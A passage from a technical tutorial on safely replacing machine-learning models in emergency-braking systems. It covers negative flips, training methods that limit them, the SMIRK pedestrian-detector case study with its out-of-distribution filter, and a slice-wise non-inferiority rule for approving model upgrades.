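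For emergency braking, a team needs a second table for harmless scenes, in which a negative flip is a new false alarm. The team can also use the two tables to tell a threshold change from retraining. Lowering the threshold of a fixed model cannot produce a negative flip among pedestrians, because every score that met the old threshold also meets the new one, so all the negative flips occur in harmless scenes. Retraining can produce flips in both directions in both tables, so candidate 1 may differ from the incumbent on hundreds of cases even though its totals match.

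The rate is limited as a safety measure because it gives a flip in one image of a pedestrian the same weight as missing the pedestrian throughout the encounter, and it does not account for injuries. It is most useful for finding cases to examine. If 40 of the 90 flips involved children, for instance, the team would have found a problem that the overall improvement concealed.

### Adding or reweighting data

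Training reduces the total loss over all examples, so the weight of each example affects which trade-offs between errors lower the loss. If a team counts every missed child five times and every missed adult once, a parameter change that detects one more child but misses four more adults lowers the loss, and training will tend to make it. Adding images of children has a similar effect, although new images also carry new information. Giving all pedestrians more weight raises their scores relative to the background and may achieve little more than lowering the threshold would.

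Reweighting does not reliably prevent negative flips either. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to the training images that the old model had classified correctly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it increased them from 7.77% to 11.07% and raised the error rate from 41.06% to 45.47%. They found it hard to choose a weight large enough to help without making the model memorise its examples.

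More training data usually improves a model's average accuracy but still introduces new errors on individual cases. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per class, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the test images were negative flips, meaning that the old model classified them correctly and the new one did not.

Adding a new class to a classifier can make it worse at recognizing the old ones. A classifier gives each class a score, and its margin on an image is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest of the others. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that new classes leave less space between classes and shrink these margins, so that a slight shift in the scores can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one of their small demonstrations, adding a class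 for dogs interfered with the recognition of cats. A road detector could similarly get worse at recognizing pedestrians after its developers add a class for people on electric scooters.

In one ImageNet experiment, the old model was trained on 500 classes and the new one on 1,000. With ordinary training, the error rate on the original 500 classes rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, and 9.15% of the images were negative flips, meaning the old model classified them correctly and the new one did not. When the new model also used a larger network, the error rate on those classes fell to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images were still negative flips.

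### Training for robustness

A team that wants a model to resist stickers or other manipulation may use adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches within a set limit for the small alteration that most increases the loss, and the model trains on the altered image. The model then has to give the same answer for every alteration within that limit, so it can no longer depend on faint details that an attacker could erase. Accuracy on ordinary images may fall because some of those details help the model there.

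*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) measured the error rates of seven published classifiers of small photographs, with and without an attack. Replacing the third most robust classifier with the second most robust reduced the error rate under attack from 40.65% to 39.45% but raised the error rate without an attack from 12.89% to 14.68%.

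They also looked for robustness flips, which are images on which no attack they tried succeeded against the old model but one succeeded against the new model. They ran the attack separately on each model, because an alteration designed for one may not work on another. Whenever they replaced a model with one that was more robust on average, between about 2% and 6% of the test images were robustness flips.

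In one such update, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. This small net improvement came from 144 of the 2,000 test images becoming protected while 126 others became vulnerable. Attackers who can find out which images are newly vulnerable will choose those, which makes the update worse than the error rates suggest. A team that releases a security fix should therefore rerun the attacks that the previous model resisted, as well as the one the fix is meant to stop.

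### Fine-tuning for a new site and compressing the model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often with images from a new city or hospital. If the team uses only the new images, errors at the old site no longer contribute to the loss, so nothing in the training prevents them from increasing. Including the old images reduces this problem but does not remove it.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with text classifiers, keeping all the old training data. On three datasets, adding data caused negative flips of 3.0% to 3.4% when training restarted from a general-purpose language model, and 1.6% to 2.8% when it continued from the old classifier. Yan and colleagues likewise found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the old model's parameters still had negative flips.

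A team can avoid the conflict between sites by keeping a separate model for each, but it then has several models to test and monitor, and the car or hospital system must reliably select the right one.

Compressing a model by storing its parameters at lower precision shifts every score slightly. If the detection threshold is 0.6, a distant pedestrian whose score drops from 0.61 to 0.59 becomes a missed detection, and a shadow whose score rises from 0.59 to 0.61 becomes a false alarm. Objects that already score close to the threshold are most at risk, and these are often small, distant or badly lit. Errors can cancel out in the totals, so the average can stay almost unchanged even when results for these objects get worse.

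Replacing the network with a smaller design is a bigger change. Yan and colleagues compared many pairs of published image classifiers and found negative flips, images that the old network classified correctly and the new one got wrong, in every update, whether the new network was larger or smaller. Even when the much deeper ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early network with a far higher error rate, about 3% of the images were negative flips.

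### Training methods that limit negative flips

Researchers have tried to keep the incumbent's successes by building them into the training. The method of Yan and colleagues, called focal distillation, adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ [α + β · r] · D

Here D is the difference between the two models' outputs on a training image, r is 1 if the old model was right about the image and 0 if it was wrong, and λ sets the strength of the whole term. With the paper's preferred values, α = 1 and β = 5, departing from the old model is penalized six times as heavily where it was right as where it was wrong. These values gave 2.35% negative flips. Weighting all images equally (β = 0) gave 3.90%, and raising β to 20 gave 6.94%, slightly more than with no treatment.

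Schumann and colleagues leave the training alone and average the parameters afterwards:

new parameters = α · (old parameters) + (1 − α) · (fine-tuned parameters)

An α of 0 gives the fine-tuned model and an α of 1 gives the old one. The team can try many values without retraining, and the averaged model takes no longer to run than either of the two. Averaging works because fine-tuning starts from the old model and stays fairly close to it. When the models were trained independently, some averages of them had low accuracy.

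These methods worked less well when classes were added. Focal distillation reduced negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.37%, and averaging gave no benefit on one of three text datasets. Ricci and colleagues designed their method for this case. During training they add a constant to the scores of the new classes, which makes those classes artificially easy, so training produces wider margins for the old ones. They remove the constant when the model goes into use. They also keep the outputs close to the old model's where that model is right, and close to an ordinary retrained model's where that one is right.

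The table compares each method with an ordinary update.

| Update | Source | Negative flips, ordinary → treated | Overall error, ordinary → treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images and design, new seed | Yan and colleagues | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% |
| Twice as many images per class | Yan and colleagues | 3.98% → 2.85% | 23.65% → 24.77% |
| More requests to a voice assistant | Schumann and colleagues | 3.3% → 1.4% | 16.6% → 16.6% |
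| A new category of news article | Schumann and colleagues | 3.5% → 3.6% | 12.1% → 12.4% |
| Twice as many image classes | Ricci and colleagues | 9.15% → 6.02% | 32.88% → 34.12% |

The reductions often come with worse performance elsewhere. In the last row, the error rate on the old classes fell from 28.40% to 25.46%. Because ImageNet has the same number of test images in each class, the overall figures imply that the error rate on the new classes rose from about 37% to 43%. A second version of the method kept the overall error rate at 32.76% with 6.09% negative flips, but its error rate on the new classes also rose, to about 41%. In a road detector with pedestrians as an old class and scooter riders as a new one, this would mean fewer errors on pedestrians but more on scooter riders.

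Focal distillation also prevents some repairs. The share of cases that an update repairs equals the old error rate, minus the new error rate, plus the negative flip rate. For the update with twice as many images, the repaired share is 8.9% with ordinary training and 6.5% with focal distillation. Focal distillation therefore reduced repairs by 2.4 percentage points, while it reduced negative flips by 1.1 points.

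Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many times worse a negative flip is than a missed repair. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses this ratio to decide when to replace stored labels for a large collection of images. A new label replaces the old one only if it is more probable by a factor larger than the ratio. With a ratio of 10, a new label with a probability of 0.80 would replace an old one with a probability of 0.05 but not one with a probability of 0.15.

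For a photo collection, it is reasonable to treat new mistakes as especially serious, because users notice them. The case is weaker for emergency braking. A missed pedestrian suffers the same injury whether or not the previous model would have detected them, and on that view the exchange above is a bad one. One reason to still give negative flips some extra weight is that, as Träuble and colleagues point out, citing earlier work, drivers learn when they can rely on an automated system, and an update can make that experience misleading. A team has to decide how much this matters before it uses a method that sacrifices repairs.

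Protecting accuracy can also sharply reduce robustness. Angioni and colleagues used focal distillation to fine-tune the new model in ten updates that had improved both properties on average but caused many robustness flips. Compared with installing the new model without fine-tuning, this lowered the ordinary error rate by an average of 4.62 percentage points but raised the error rate under attack by an average of 15.14 points. In the worst case, the ordinary error rate fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, while the error rate under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%.

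The proposed method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, uses attacked images throughout. It has three aims: to classify those images correctly, to stay close to the more robust new model, and to stay close to the old model wherever that one resisted the attack. On average, it reduced the ordinary error rate by 1.62 points and negative flips by 1.00 point, while the error rate under attack rose by 0.29 points. The method therefore improved accuracy while roughly preserving robustness. However, robustness flips fell by only 0.18 points on average, or about four images in 2,000, and in one of the ten updates they rose from 4% to 5%.

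Another idea is to keep both models and use the old one when the new one is likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tested this on updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every new version was more accurate on average, but negative flips persisted, and no signal reliably predicted them across tasks and updates. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence separated flips from other cases fairly well, but only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. In real use nobody knows which questions those are, and without that knowledge the new model's confidence was little better than chance at identifying flips.

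They then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three trials they describe in detail had a clear net gain, of about three programming problems out of 164 (1.8 points). In the other two, the old model's own errors largely cancelled the benefit. Running two models in a car would also take more computing time.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) still uses the negative flip rate, but leaves the answering model unchanged and only adds the option of declining to answer. The number of correct answers lost then depends on one adjustable veto threshold. In emergency braking, declining to answer affects safety, as rejecting an input with a filter does, because it usually means not braking.

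These experiments show that negative flips are common and that training can reduce them. None of them used a braking system, however, and their percentages do not apply to a pedestrian detector with different images and far lower error rates.

### Burton's causal model

The methods so far change the model. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, includes what happens after the model has produced its output. Burton traces each failure through a chain of causes:

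1. Something in development, such as a shortage of night images, leaves the model with a weakness.
2. A triggering condition, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing, exposes the weakness.
3. The model produces an error.
4. Later processing fails to correct the error, and the system acts unsafely.

Engineers can break the chain early with design-time measures, such as better training data, or late with operation-time measures, such as a check on the model's output. The assurance case then needs four kinds of evidence: measured failure rates for the whole system, tests of particular weaknesses in the model, how well the operation-time measures work, and how well the design-time measures work.

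A model usually has to meet several safety goals, each with its own acceptance criterion, and these criteria may conflict. Burton therefore treats assurance as an optimisation problem. The team adjusts the model and the measures around it, collects new evidence, and repeats this until all the criteria are met. If the criteria are never all met, the team has to restrict the function, for example by limiting its operating conditions.

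A pedestrian detector's false alarms are easier to correct afterwards than its misses. A later check can reject a false alarm, for instance because the supposed pedestrian appears in only one image or moves impossibly fast, but a missed pedestrian leaves no output to check. Burton concludes that it may be better to design the model for few misses, accept some scattered false alarms, and remove those later.

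At a threshold of 0.6, the incumbent in the threshold table misses 200 pedestrians and raises 40 false alarms. The team lowers the threshold to 0.5, which gives 120 misses and 100 false alarms, then adds a check that rejects 70% of the false alarms, leaving 30. If the check also wrongly rejects 0.3% of the 9,880 detected pedestrians, it adds about 30 misses, for a total of about 150. Both errors are then lower than at the start. But if the check rejected 1% of them, the total would be about 219 misses, and the system would be worse at its main task than before the change.

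A measure's diagnostic coverage is the share of errors it catches, here 70%. It depends on both the model and the check. Burton notes that scattered errors are easier to filter out than consecutive ones, so if a retrained model has fewer but longer false alarms, the same check may catch only 30% of them. A team that relied on the check when it lowered the threshold has to measure the coverage again for every candidate model. It also has to measure any delay the check adds, since Uber's operation-time measure against false alarms suppressed braking for one second.

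Burton's paper presents a framework, and its pedestrian example lists weaknesses, measures and metrics without testing how well the measures or metrics work. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can fully know how often each situation occurs on the road, so any failure rate calculated this way is an approximation.

### Which trade-offs a team can remove

With a fixed model and fixed inputs, if the scores of pedestrians and other objects overlap, the team can only reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, when it moves the detection threshold. Reweighting the same data mostly moves errors from one group to another, although it can help if the original weights were poorly chosen.

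More data can improve the whole curve when the model makes mistakes because it has had too few examples. The most robust of the seven classifiers that Angioni and colleagues compared came from work that used additional unlabelled images. It had the lowest error rates, 10.31% on ordinary images and 36.70% under attack. The next most robust model had gained robustness but lost accuracy. The two models also differed in other ways, so extra data may not explain the whole improvement. Despite its better averages, replacing the third most robust model with the most robust one still caused negative flips on 2.39% of images and robustness flips on 4.95%.

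A better model can help without any new data. The simplest way to get one is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained models so errors specific to one seed tend to cancel out. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, combining the five street-scene detectors raised the mean average precision from 51.46 to 54.29. Because this score covers many thresholds, the rise reflects a better precision-recall curve rather than a different point on the old one. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that ensembles of as few as five medical models, with the option to abstain, greatly reduced disagreement over individual cases and improved accuracy.

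Ensembles also reduce flips. When Yan and colleagues replaced one ensemble of 16 networks with another, negative flips fell to 1.70%, and the error rate was more than four percentage points lower than for single networks. But an ensemble of 16 needs about 16 times the computation. In a car, that may mean a slower response or a more expensive processor, so the team now has to balance accuracy against time instead of one error against another.

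The team cannot fix some errors with camera data alone. If a pedestrian in the dark produces the same image as an empty road, training cannot teach the model to tell them apart. Burton suggests using radar to find pedestrians whom the camera model has missed.

The trade-off can remain even with a second sensor. Suppose the camera model misses 2% of pedestrians and has false alarms in 0.4% of harmless scenes, while a radar detector misses 5% and has false alarms in 1%. If their errors are independent and the car brakes when either reports a pedestrian, misses fall to 0.1%, but false alarms rise to about 1.4%. If it brakes only when both report one, false alarms almost disappear, but misses rise to 6.9%.

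The gain comes from adjusting the thresholds as well. With a lower threshold, the camera misses 1.2% of pedestrians and has false alarms in 1% of harmless scenes. Suppose the radar, with a much lower threshold, misses 0.5% and has false alarms in 10%. If the car now requires both sensors to agree, it misses 1.7% of pedestrians and has false alarms in 0.1% of harmless scenes. Both rates are better than those of the camera alone at its original threshold. This calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, so the team has to test the two together, especially in conditions such as heavy rain that may affect both.

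## Worked example: adding an input filter to a pedestrian detector

A team can try to reduce ghost braking without retraining the detector by adding a filter that rejects inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection). If the filter rejects an object, the car does not brake for it, even if the detector reported a pedestrian. The filter may also reject real pedestrians.

SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking demonstrator from Sweden, is a well-documented example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK's learned components, with test results for the detector with and without the filter. RISE forbids the use of SMIRK in real vehicles on its code page, *SMIRK*. The system runs only in a simulator, so its error rates are not evidence of how well the detectors in today's cars perform.

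### The system and its two hazards

SMIRK is designed to operate only on a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It decides whether to brake in four steps.

1. Radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is below 4 seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
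3. If it finds one, the filter compares the object with the training data, and a few simple rules check that it is physically plausible (pedestrians do not fly, for example).
4. If the object passes, the car brakes.

The hazard analysis rated two hazards by severity and by controllability, meaning how well the people involved can prevent the harm.

| Hazard | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
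| Missed pedestrian | Very high, with a high risk of death | High, because the driver can brake |
| Ghost braking | High, and possibly fatal | Very low, because the driver cannot counteract it |

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) concluded from the same analysis that ghost braking was the main hazard, so the team added a filter against false alarms. However, the controllability rating for missed pedestrians is questionable, because emergency braking matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian and is therefore unlikely to brake in time. If missed pedestrians were rated less controllable, they would become the main hazard, and a filter that adds misses would be harder to justify.

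### How the filter works

The filter is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers (1,024 here) and then tries to rebuild it. It learns from the training images, so it tends to rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software measures the difference as

error = (1 / n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is one of the n values in the original image and x′ᵢ is the rebuilt value. If the error exceeds 0.004, the filter rejects the object. The team chose this limit so that the filter would reject about as many images as there were outliers in the data set aside for tuning.

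At first the team gave the filter the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object made too little difference to the total error. The team then cropped the image to the detector's box and stretched the crop to a standard shape, so the filter responds mostly to the object's appearance, including a pedestrian's clothing.

### Results against the requirements

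The simulator offers eight human figures and five grey shapes. Each appears in only one of the three data sets.

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

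Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification tests. The table shows the four main numerical requirements, with results for the detector alone and then with the filter.

| Requirement | Limit used in the tests | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% → 95.9% | 96.1% → 94.4% |
| Missed detections within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |
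| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.21% → 0.24% | 0.13% → 2.3% |

Without the filter, the detector exceeds the false-alarm limit on both data sets. The team had set its decision threshold at 0.448 to meet that limit on the tuning data, but the detector then mistook many of the new shapes for people. Borg and colleagues report that the system meets every requirement with the filter added.

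One of those passes is doubtful. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. Under the written limit, the detector alone passes at 0.13%, but adding the filter raises the rate to 2.3%, which fails.

### The cost in missed pedestrians

The counts within 80 metres show how differently the filter performed on the two data sets.

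| Data set | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 → 13 | 173 → 193 |
| Verification | 330 → 23 | 210 → 2,972 |

The filter removed about 22 false alarms for each miss it added on the internal test data, but on the verification data it added nine misses for each false alarm it removed. If the team had relied on its internal tests, it would have seen almost no downside to the filter.

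All 2,762 added misses were within 50 metres of the car, where the total rose from 165 to 2,927. (One table also gives 2,972 for this distance, apparently a misprint, since only 2,927 fits the number of pedestrians in the images.) The miss rate there rose almost eighteenfold but still met the 7% limit, because the limit was so far above the detector's original miss rate.

The ratio of nine to one is unfavourable to the filter partly because the test data contain far more images of pedestrians than of shapes. The published totals imply that only 708 of the 158,066 verification images within 80 metres came from the scenarios with shapes. The detector alone reported a pedestrian in 306 of those 708 images (43%), and the filter removed all these false alarms. It added misses in only 1.8% of the pedestrian images. If a car approached such shapes as often as it approached pedestrians, the filter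 would prevent about 24 false alarms for each miss it added.

The same imbalance weakens the false-alarm requirement. A detector that mistakes 43% of shapes for people has a false-alarm rate of only 0.21% per image because nearly all the images show pedestrians. Adding more pedestrian images would lower the rate further without improving the detector. Limiting false alarms per harmless object approached, rather than per image, would avoid this problem.

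Even the 43% depends on cubes and pyramids, which are poor substitutes for the signs, shadows and animals on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits the variety of harmless objects, because someone has to script everything that appears in a scene.

### Which pedestrians the filter rejected

The verification results by slice, at all distances, show that the added misses fell mainly on one group.

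| Slice | Misses, detector alone | Misses with filter | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male pedestrians | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Female pedestrians | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

Male pedestrians account for 92% of the added misses. This slice almost certainly consists of the construction worker alone, because he is the only adult man in the verification data. The results table labels the slice only as males, so this is inferred from the data split.

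Borg and colleagues do not discuss this result. Their log of known errors covers children and partly visible pedestrians, and they check the requirements separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome slice. However, most misses among children involved a child more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover. Only 61 of the 2,762 added misses involved a pedestrian at the edge of the image, so partial visibility does not explain the filter's errors either.

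The worker's clothing is a plausible cause. The development data included business clothes but no work clothes, and the filter rarely rejected the woman wearing business clothes in the verification data. Testing the same simulated man in both outfits would show whether clothing was responsible.

The miss rate for the worker probably exceeds the 7% limit. AI Sweden, which hosts the data, states on its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* that each figure performs the same 616 scenarios. About a third of the images within 50 metres should therefore show the worker, which gives an estimated miss rate of 8–9% for him. The rate for children is 0.81%. The detector meets the requirement only because the team applied the limit to all pedestrians together.

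Some production cars have also had trouble with work clothing, though not necessarily because of an input filter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tested three 2023 models at night with a dummy in various outfits. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that two of the three did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The third avoided the dummy in all but one of its trials.

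In later tests by the American motoring association AAA, the systems avoided 60% of night collisions, compared with none in 2019 (*Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers*, 2025). But high-visibility clothing still had unpredictable effects, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA* report.

### From one rejected image to a missed encounter

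SMIRK's filter follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". After it rejects an object in one image, it rejects that object in all later images. The filter can do this because each scenario has only one object. The rule stops a cone from triggering the brakes if it looks odd in one image and like a pedestrian in the next.

With the rule, a single wrong rejection of a pedestrian means the car never brakes for them. Without it, the same error might delay braking by a tenth of a second, since the camera takes ten images a second. A car at 70 km/h travels 1.9 metres in that time.

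The risk grows if a pedestrian has to pass several checks before the car brakes. If the chance of rejection is 9% in each image and errors are independent, the chance of failing at least one of five checks is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. The true figure would probably be lower because errors would tend to cluster, as with the No Entry signs.

The full system did much better in simulated drives than one might expect from these figures. The team selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. In all 25, SMIRK braked at the first image after the time to collision fell below 4 seconds. It also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with slightly altered values, and it never braked for a shape in 13 further scenarios.

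SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 scenarios. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Both still counted as successes because the requirement was to begin braking.

These drives are good evidence that the parts of the system work together but weak evidence about rare rejections. Only four of the 25 scenarios used the construction worker. If the system failed to brake in 9% of encounters with him, it would still pass all four of a randomly chosen set of encounters about 69% of the time (0.91⁴).

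### Switching the filter off at close range

During development, the team found that the filter could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared using the filter at all distances with using it only beyond 10, 20 or 30 metres. It was most accurate when used only beyond 30 metres, but that setting would have left more of the road without protection against ghost braking. They chose 10 metres as a compromise.

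Below 10 metres, the detector therefore decides without the filter. This helps a pedestrian who first appears at 8 metres, but if the rule about anomalies still applies, it doesn't help one whom the filter has already rejected at 12 metres.

The verification results suggest that a longer cut-off is worth considering. Between 50 and 80 metres, the filter removed 150 false alarms and added no misses. Within 50 metres, it removed 157 false alarms but caused all 2,762 of the added misses. A filter that worked only beyond 50 metres would have left 180 false alarms within 80 metres, or 0.11% of images, just over the limit of 0.1%. On the internal test data, the rate would have been 0.18%. This cut-off would therefore have missed the requirement on both sets, but it would have avoided every added miss.

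### The score used to select the model

Borg and colleagues also warn that the score a team uses to select a model contains decisions about trade-offs. Their detector came from a software package called YOLOv5, which keeps the version with the highest score during training. By default, that score is

score = 0.1 · AP(0.5) + 0.9 · AP(0.5 to 0.95)

AP is average precision, as in the stop-sign example. The number in brackets is the threshold for how closely the detector's box must match the true one, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second term averages AP over ten such thresholds, so the default score strongly favours models that place their boxes precisely.

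For emergency braking, finding the pedestrian matters more than drawing a tight box. The team could have added terms to the score for groups such as children, but they used AP(0.5) alone because it was simpler and easier to interpret.

Their simpler score barely reflects the additional misses caused by the filter. On the verification data within 80 metres, misses increased fourteenfold, but the score fell only from 0.9945 to 0.988. On the internal test data, it rose from 0.9948 to 0.995. A team relying on this score would have accepted the filter after the internal tests.

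The definition of a correct box also affects the false-alarm count. If the detector finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the test records a false alarm, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled with this, and they recommend training the whole project team on what the measures mean.

### What a reviewer should ask before accepting the filter

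The published evidence supports the claim that the filter rejects simple shapes. It does not yet justify accepting the filter for all the pedestrians within SMIRK's operating conditions, which include road workers. A reviewer should put these questions to the team:

- Which limit applies to the five-image sequences, 1% or 3%? If someone relaxed it, the safety case should give the reason and the date, so that a reader can tell whether the change came before or after the test results.

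- How often does the complete system fail to brake for each human figure? The answer requires many more simulated encounters with the construction worker, with the rule about anomalies switched on and then off.

- Could another change reduce false alarms at a lower cost? The team could raise the decision threshold or train the detector on more kinds of harmless object. Adding images of cylinders had already proved essential for teaching it to distinguish people from shapes.

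- What happens if the filter rejects a pedestrian after the car has started to brake? Releasing the brakes at that point would create a hazard that a count of braking decisions would not reveal.

- Can the driver really take over after a rejection? The safety case relies on this, but the driver may have less than 4 seconds and may not be watching the road. The team should test it with inattentive drivers.

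- Why did braking have so little effect in one of the two collisions? The car was travelling at 16 m/s towards a pedestrian 20 metres away who was running towards it, which left about a second to brake. It hit her at 15.99 m/s, although a second of hard braking should have reduced its speed much more.

- Which data will the team use to verify a corrected filter? If it adds the construction worker to the training images or uses his results to choose a new cut-off, the present verification data will no longer be independent. The team will need new figures in other unfamiliar clothes.

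## Deciding whether a new model may replace the old one

A new model can beat the old one on average and still be worse for children or at night, and every test result depends partly on which examples the team happened to collect. The team therefore needs to set a release rule before seeing the results, and the rule has to cover each slice of the data and allow for chance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) describe such a rule in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* and simulate how often it and some common alternatives would release a harmful model.

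### The release procedure

1. Keep the incumbent. The team stores the exact model now in use, so that it can continue with it if the candidate fails.
2. Fix the terms. The team defines the slices, the score for each example, the tolerance for each slice (the largest loss it would accept) and the acceptable probability of releasing a harmful model, often 5%.
3. Freeze the candidate. Developers may train and compare as many models as they like on development data, but they then choose one and stop changing it.
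4. Test both models on the same fresh examples, which the developers have never used.
5. Release or fall back. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if it passes a non-inferiority test on every slice. Otherwise the incumbent stays and the attempt is over. A repaired candidate needs new test data.

For emergency braking, the slices should cover both safety goals. On a slice of pedestrians, a model scores 1 for each pedestrian it detects and 0 for each miss. On a slice of harmless scenes, it scores 1 for each scene without a false alarm. A candidate that finds more pedestrians only because it reports more detections overall will tend to fail on the harmless scenes.

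Passing this test shows that the candidate is not much worse than the incumbent. It doesn't show that either model meets the limits derived from the safety goals, so the team has to test for that separately. The 5% limits the chance that a harmful candidate passes, not the share of released models that are harmful. If developers submitted only harmful candidates, about one in twenty might pass, and every released model would be harmful.

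### "No harm detected" is not evidence of safety

Let D be the candidate's true average score on a slice minus the incumbent's, so that a negative D is a loss. The team measures an estimate D̂ with standard error σ, which is the typical size of the chance error in D̂. The tolerance is ε, and for a 5% error rate z is 1.645. Two rules look alike but work in opposite directions:

- No harm detected: release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε
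- Non-inferiority: release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε

The no-harm rule blocks a new model only if its loss exceeds the tolerance even under an optimistic reading of the data. The non-inferiority rule is stricter, releasing a new model only if its loss stays within the tolerance even under a pessimistic reading.

The invented candidate missed 75 of 500 children, and the incumbent missed 60. Suppose the candidate missed 30 children that the incumbent detected, but detected 15 that the incumbent missed, and the team tolerates a loss of 1 percentage point. D̂ is then −3 points and σ is about 1.3 points. The optimistic reading is a loss of 0.8 points, so the candidate passes the no-harm rule despite missing 25% more children than the incumbent. The pessimistic reading is a loss of 5.2 points, so it fails the non-inferiority rule. A smaller test would have increased σ and made the no-harm rule easier to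 pass, so a team using this rule benefits from testing less.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate whose true loss on one slice was 0.022, just over a tolerance of 0.02, while every other slice improved by 0.08. Each slice had 512 examples. The table shows how often three rules released this candidate in 20,000 trials.

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss is within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
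| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The "exact" test calculates its probabilities directly from the distribution of the scores, without a normal approximation. The no-harm rule got worse with more slices because this version applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence of harm on each slice before the rule blocks a new model.

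The simulated candidate was only slightly over the limit, so releasing it would have done little damage. But by a normal approximation, the no-harm rule with 32 slices would also pass a candidate with twice the tolerated loss on one slice (0.04) about three times in four.

### Why the number of slices needs no correction

The candidate has to succeed on every slice, so the tests don't need the tightening that statisticians usually apply when they run many. That tightening is for cases where a single success is enough, because with 32 tests, one is likely to succeed by luck.

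For each slice s, let pₛ be the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true loss were exactly at the tolerance. With K slices, the rule is to release only if

max(p₁, …, p_K) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable error rate. Suppose the candidate is in fact too bad at night. To release it, the team would have to see it pass the night test, and the probability of that is at most α. The other slices can only add reasons to reject it. The overall error rate therefore stays at or below α for any number of slices, even if results on different slices are correlated. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and Zhang and colleagues present it as an established result. A team that also wants to publish a separate guarantee for each slice, with all of them holding at once, still needs a correction.

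More slices make it harder for a good candidate to pass, because bad luck on any one slice is enough to fail it. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the candidate was better by 0.01 on every slice, again with 512 examples each. It passed in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Adding the unnecessary correction reduced the pass rate to 16% with eight slices and to zero with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice and no correction, the candidate passed almost every time.

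### Choosing among several candidates

If the team may release any candidate that passes, the test needs a correction for the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly harmful, and tested each on 2,048 examples at a 5% error rate. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by 100, and so testing each candidate at 0.05%, reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent, but models from one team tend to make similar mistakes, so the uncorrected error would probably be lower in practice, though still well above 5%.

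Dividing the error rate among candidates makes each one harder to approve. A team can instead set the order of candidates in advance, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The team can then release a harmful model only if the first harmful one in the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a bad order can end the process before a good candidate is tested. Choosing one candidate on development data, as in step 3, avoids both problems and needs no correction.

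### How many examples the test needs

Power is the probability that a good candidate passes. Zhang and colleagues give a number of examples per slice that is enough to reach a power of 1 − β, whatever the distribution of the scores:

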